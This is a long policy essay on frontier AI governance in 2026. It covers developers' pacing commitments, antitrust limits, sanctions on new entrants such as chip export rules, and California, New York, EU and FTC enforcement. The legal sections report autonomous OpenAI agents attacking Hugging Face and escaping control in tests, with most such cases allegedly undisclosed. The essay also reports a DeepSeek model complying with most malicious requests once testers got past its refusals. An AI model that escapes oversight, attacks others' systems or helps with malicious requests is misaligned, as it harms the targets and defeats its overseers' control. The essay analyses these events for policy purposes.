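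OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work existed yet and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the company has plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's work resembles an ordinary contract, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

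His distinction is sound, and it complicates the case for peer pressure. Altman made his promise within hours of Amodei's, before any accord, so Anthropic's example very probably prompted it. But by the time OpenAI acted, it had also promised the president that it would hire an outside evaluator, and it had worked with Apollo and METR before. What it delivered is closer to the weaker of its two promises. A rival can prompt a company to match its pledge but cannot inspect the company's offices to check whether the access is real.

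### A six-week delay

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

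As a second measure, described as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. The waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models and each generation speeds up the next.

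The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods.

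| Measure | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work | Lifland |
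| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they share a model, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period of fast progress. Even then, the gains fall far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

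These estimates measure how much the training delay postpones the arrival of capabilities, which was not its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, such a forecast would not show the benefit. A comment under StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. Lifland also sees value in practising the waiting period now.

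No rival shamed Anthropic into the delay, and the company's own policy did not require it. The delay is evidence against the view that a competitive developer can never slow down alone, which was part of Anthropic's argument for rewriting the policy nine months earlier. Sacks's dare and the companies' wish for favourable legislation may have contributed to the delay. It will test Amodei's theory only if competitors copy it, and by 5 December they had had five days to do so.

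### Who would write the rules?

Anthropic could take all these steps alone. Agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally harder, because US antitrust law restricts deals between rivals that limit what they sell. Amodei wrote in September that coordinating on pace would need an exemption. AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration meant that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors.

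Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had made that charge the day after Amodei's essay. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but described a few dominant companies writing them under an antitrust waiver as a "cartel". He gave two precedents. In 1975 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid these firms for their ratings, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and service.

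Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere would have to follow rules that larger competitors wrote. But smaller developers' complaints about the unpublished White House framework give his concern some basis. Hanley and Rao, who do not run an AI company, reached a similar conclusion in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead.

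The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If that is right, supporters of coordination can fairly argue that a ban on agreements protects customers but also helps keep the race going. Gomez's precedents show how such an agreement can go wrong, but not that the industry can manage without one.

Amodei's second reply, in his November essay, is that legislators would write the rules. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block a dangerous one. That would give Cohere the same formal voice as Anthropic. It would also recreate much of the system Gomez criticised, with officially approved evaluators, unless the agency published its criteria and the evaluators' pay came from another source. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent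 evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better than paying Accenture directly.

Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before acting on safety. This is true of measures a company can decide on alone, such as evaluators and delays, but it doesn't help with a joint slowdown, and even public agreement carries some legal risk. Within eight days of the September statements, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver.

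The suit has not yet established that praising a competitor's essay amounts to an agreement. The law is a more serious obstacle to the sanction that worked on Usenet, where volunteers could jointly refuse a provider's messages because they were not its competitors. If the leading AI developers jointly refused to deal with a reckless newcomer, or pressed cloud companies to cut it off, they would be competitors acting together against a rival, and they would need a much better defence than Usenet's volunteers did.

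## What could hold new AI developers to safety rules?

Laws that apply to any company selling in a large market could hold new AI developers to safety rules, and so could suppliers that those developers cannot replace. Criticism from established rivals is unlikely to move companies that need nothing from those rivals. By December 2026 several such laws were in force and the US government had tightened its control of advanced chips, but both left gaps. American state laws required the least of young companies with little revenue, and the chip rules depended on where a company had its headquarters, not on how safely it behaved.

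### Who are the new entrants?

A new entrant is a developer that nears the frontier after others have agreed on the rules. In late 2026 the best known were Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which publish the weights of many of their models. Their best models trail the American leaders by some months, possibly up to nine according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

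People who left the leading AI companies have founded their own laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Reflection AI, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models in the United States.

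The Chinese companies have published less about severe risks than the American leaders. Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit to write a policy on these risks, but METR's 2025 list of companies with such a policy had twelve names, none of them Chinese. One of the twelve was Magic, a small American start-up, so a company does not have to be large to write one.

Some Chinese developers publish safety test results. In a September 2025 Nature paper, DeepSeek rated its R1 model's own safety as moderate, about level with an older OpenAI model, and higher when the model ran behind DeepSeek's separate filter. People who download the weights do not have to use the filter. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, compared with 8% for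 American models. The US government treats DeepSeek as a competitor, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Both results concern models that are now more than a year old.

It is harder to judge the Western start-ups, because a company with no public model has no system card to publish.

The two groups also depend on the leading developers to different degrees.

| What they need | Chinese open-weight developers | Newly funded Western laboratories |
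|---|---|---|
| The leaders' approval | Hardly at all | Somewhat, through former colleagues and shared investors |
| Staff | Mostly hired in China | Often hired from the leaders |
| Customers | Many users download the models free | Largely the same businesses the leaders serve |
| The leaders' models | Some have trained on their answers | Little public evidence |
| Computing power | American chips, partly rented abroad | American chips, mostly rented |

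Amodei's idea that job candidates spread good practice from one company to the next could therefore work on Thinking Machines, but it is very unlikely to work on DeepSeek, which does not compete for the same people.

### Who could cut them off?

Usenet's volunteers had most success against providers that had something to lose. Several groups can now take something away from an AI developer.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Who controls it | How developers can evade it |
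|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing access to models or research | Developers that want the leaders' products or knowledge | Leading developers | Resellers, accounts under false names |
| Stopping copying through a model's answers | Developers that train on a rival's answers | Leading developers | New accounts, other models |
| Cloud companies' terms | Developers that rent computers | A few large cloud companies | Smaller cloud companies, their own data centres |
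| Customers' terms | Developers that sell to governments and big firms | The customers | Other markets, free downloads |
| Chip licences | Chinese-owned developers | The US government | Front companies, smuggling, Chinese chips |

Leading developers already refuse some customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company majority-owned by shareholders from China or other unsupported countries, wherever the company was based. Buyers can still go through resellers.

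Refusing to share research is a worse sanction. The most useful things a newcomer could learn from the leaders are how to test for dangerous abilities and how to stop a model from helping with a weapon, and withholding that knowledge would make the newcomer's models more dangerous. Companies that want to punish a reckless rival would do better to withhold the methods that make models more capable.

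### Copying through outputs

Distillation means training a model to imitate the answers of a more capable one. A developer can open accounts with a rival, send the rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

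Anthropic had the same problem as the provider that closed Canter and Siegel's account in 1994, because the people it banned could open another account. But it had better tools for detecting misconduct. An AI company can look for suspicious patterns across all its accounts at once, whereas a provider in 1994 relied on complaints.

The countermeasures seem to be working to some extent. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The evidence rests on unnamed sources, and Z.ai still released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the company says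 it performs as well as models three or four times the size.

Stopping distillation mainly protects the leading developers' investment, and any benefit to public safety is incidental. It treats copiers who test their models carefully the same as those who don't, and a laboratory cannot get an exemption by publishing a good safety policy. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid any customer, Chinese or not, to use its answers to build a competing model.

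### Cloud companies and large customers

Few new laboratories own enough computers to train a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, for example, arranged in 2025 to use Google's AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, so they could require a developer to publish a safety policy before they rent it thousands of chips, or refuse to host its models.

The cloud companies' record so far is less encouraging. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering it to their cloud customers within ten days. R1 was popular, and a cloud company that refused to offer it would have lost customers to a competitor. All three cloud companies also develop AI models or own shares in companies that do, so acting together against a newcomer would raise an antitrust problem. A rule that each company set independently and also applied to its own models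 would carry less legal risk.

Governments and large firms can make demands as buyers. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. A US defence contract was one of several reasons for xAI to publish its overdue safety documents. But a customer's terms have little influence on a developer that gives its model weights away to strangers.

### The November chip rule

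For AI developers, chips are the closest equivalent to the banks that spammers could not replace. American companies design most of the chips used to train leading models, and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. Chinese developers had avoided earlier restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop this.

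The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
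- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each calculation.
- Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
- A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, except for qualifying American buyers.

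The threshold of 12 million units is low by the standards of frontier training. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip released in 2022, is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the amount at which California law treats a model as a frontier model.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. That had not happened by late November, but the newspaper reported that Asian data-centre operators were already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. It also reported that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19, though other things could have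 moved the price.

A developer can try to evade the rule by renting through a company that hides its ownership, since the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. It could also split its work among unlinked data centres, although training one large model across them would be slow and awkward. The rule does not cover Chinese chips or model weights that people have already downloaded.

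A more basic fault of the rule as a safety sanction is that a developer cannot escape it by behaving better. Usenet volunteers lifted their penalties on UUNET and CompuServe once the companies had tightened their rules. Moonshot would still be subject to this rule if it published the most careful safety policy in the industry, because it is a Chinese company. The rule slows Chinese developers and may give American ones more time to be careful, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to follow anyone's safety rules. Once a company has lost its chips, its access to rival models and its American customers, other countries and companies have little left to threaten it with. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and American rivals clamping down at the same time.

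The government could make the rule conditional by licensing a fixed amount of rented computing to developers that let outside evaluators test their models. But this would conflict with the rule's purpose, since American officials want to limit Chinese capabilities however safe the models are.

### American laws that need no signature

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers whether or not they have promised anything. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), divides them into two classes.

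| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates |
| With each new model | Publish a basic report on its uses and restrictions | Also summarise the risk tests, their results and outsiders' part in them |
| Safety policy | Not required | Write, publish and follow one, and justify any important change within 30 days |
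| Use inside the company | Nothing extra | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Same |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about catastrophic risk or about following its own policy |

The law therefore turns a voluntary policy into an obligation. A large developer that breaks its own published policy can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Companies still write their own policies, so a developer could comply by promising little.

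The provisions fit established companies better than new ones. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales is not a "large" developer, so it needs no safety policy and does not face the $1 million penalties. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model, opens another gap. The count of calculations includes all later training of an existing model, but the text does not mention the computing used to build the rival's model. A company that uses distillation might therefore stay below 10²⁶ calculations with a model nearly as capable as one above that threshold.

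California's AI safety law did badly in its first serious test, when autonomous OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that state officials decided the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody, and other harm counts only if it comes from a risk that could hurt more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The only other critical incident is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

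New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. She insisted on amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, think the similarity of the two laws matters more than their differences. A developer selling in both states can then write one policy for both. Illinois has passed a similar law.

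The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and other governance researchers, makes the related argument that disclosure produces the evidence later laws will need. It also notes that California still has to settle which companies the law should cover and how to sort through incident reports. The federal government adds further uncertainty because, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI.

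### The European Union's law and code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more of the companies that trail the leading developers. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

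The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August.

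Refusing to sign has a consequence here that it lacked in the White House accord. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it does. Signing only gives a company a way to show compliance that regulators already accept.

The penalties are also larger than California's. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would risk a fine of about $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

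A Chinese developer with no office or sales in Europe has less to fear from a fine. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, and websites that host the model would probably take it down, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

### When a false safety promise breaks the law

Consumer-protection law offers another route, because it can punish a company for misdescribing its conduct even where no law requires the conduct itself. The FTC may act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A deception case usually goes like this:

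1. A company makes a claim to the public, for example that it monitors all its experimental models.
2. The FTC shows that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that would affect their choices.
3. The company accepts an order, or a court or the FTC imposes one, that forbids further deception and may require outside checks for as long as 20 years.
4. If the company breaks the order, it owes a penalty for each violation.

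Privacy promises have been enforced this way. No law had required Facebook to make promises about who could see its users' information, but the company came under an FTC order in 2012 for misleading users about this, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order.

The FTC is now looking at safety claims in a similar way. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that news of the FTC's inquiry into AI companies came out one day after executives signed the September accord at the White House. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that they covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC can use this material to compare what the companies told customers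 with what happened internally. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). These are requests for evidence, and the FTC may decide that nobody broke the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed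 only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it sued. The total could be large, because a court can count every misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 for each violation. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which may matter more to the company than the money.

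These laws apply to newcomers as well as to companies that signed the accord. But because they punish false claims, a company that promises careful monitoring takes on a legal risk that a company promising nothing largely avoids. The FTC would have almost no case against a Chinese laboratory that posts free weights without any claims about safety. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to make fewer or vaguer promises. California's SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a safety policy and forbidding them to misstate how they follow it.

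### How far does the comparison with Usenet hold?

New AI developers most resemble Usenet's commercial newcomers in their attitude to existing rules. A Chinese laboratory in 2026 has little reason to feel bound by an accord that six American companies signed in Washington, just as Canter and Siegel had little reason to respect Usenet's customs. Some new developers have also used something like throwaway accounts, such as the 24,000 accounts described in Anthropic's complaint.

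The main difference is that AI developers are few, easy to identify and expensive to run. Anyone with $30 could post to all of Usenet, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of chips, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of scarce specialists, so its developer cannot quickly start again under a new name. In the condition G < p × V, an AI developer therefore has a very large V, the value it would lose through exclusion. This makes it more like DEC in 1978 than like Canter and Siegel, provided that someone is able and willing to exclude it.

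Having only a few developers is less reassuring when a single breach can be catastrophic. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance in a given year of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that at least one does is about 23% with five developers and about 64% with 20. Each new developer raises the overall risk, even if it is no more careless than the rest.

Usenet's defences also worked after someone had broken the norm, so a single violation did little harm. Some of those defences have an equivalent for AI. Software owners can fix flaws before attackers use them, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check who is ordering a dangerous sequence. But people can't filter out a new epidemic as Usenet readers filtered out unwanted posts with kill files. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nothing like Usenet's cancel messages can delete every copy.

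Punishment afterwards may also be too small to deter. A start-up worth $5 billion might earn $200 million by releasing a model without a costly safeguard, at a 1% risk of a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion. The company can lose no more than the $5 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $50 million. If it cared only about money, it would release the model, even though the expected harm to everyone else is $10 billion. These figures are invented, but the problem applies to any company whose mistakes could cost more than it owns. Larger penalties do not solve it, because the company could not pay them. Checks before release can solve it, and so can mandatory insurance, if insurers will sell it.

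Usenet's experience is therefore a better guide to persuading companies that other people can cut off than to preventing a rare disaster.

### Do safety rules protect the incumbents or the careful?

Complying with safety rules takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and a safety team cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Established developers drafted the 2026 accord and help to shape the standards that auditors will apply. They also control some of the tools that would enforce the rules, and Gomez of Cohere has warned of a cartel. Efforts to stop distillation also invite suspicion, because developers that trained on web pages without asking the owners now forbid others to train on their models' answers.

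The case for rules is that without them, a developer that tests for months, refuses dangerous customers or delays a release bears the cost, while a rival that skips these steps reaches the market sooner and may win the customers. Clauses like OpenAI's, which tie a company's safeguards to its rivals', could then lead careful developers to weaken their safeguards too. California's legislators gave a milder version of this argument in SB 53. They wrote that the leading developers had already made it normal to publish policies, but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

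Which argument is stronger depends on the rule. A rule that requires a licence before training, or lets incumbents choose the approved auditors, could easily shut out competitors. A duty to publish a safety policy is much harder to use that way. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. A company that can afford that can also afford to pay people to write a safety policy and follow it.

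The revenue test in SB 53 therefore exempts the wrong companies. It was meant to avoid burdening small firms, but those behind the frontier are already exempt because they train with too little computing power. The test mainly helps laboratories with rich investors and few customers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have covered such laboratories, because it was based on how much a company spent on computing for its models. The governor's amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue.

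By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The law requires it to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers", a description that fits a start-up with billions of dollars in the bank even if it has sold nothing.
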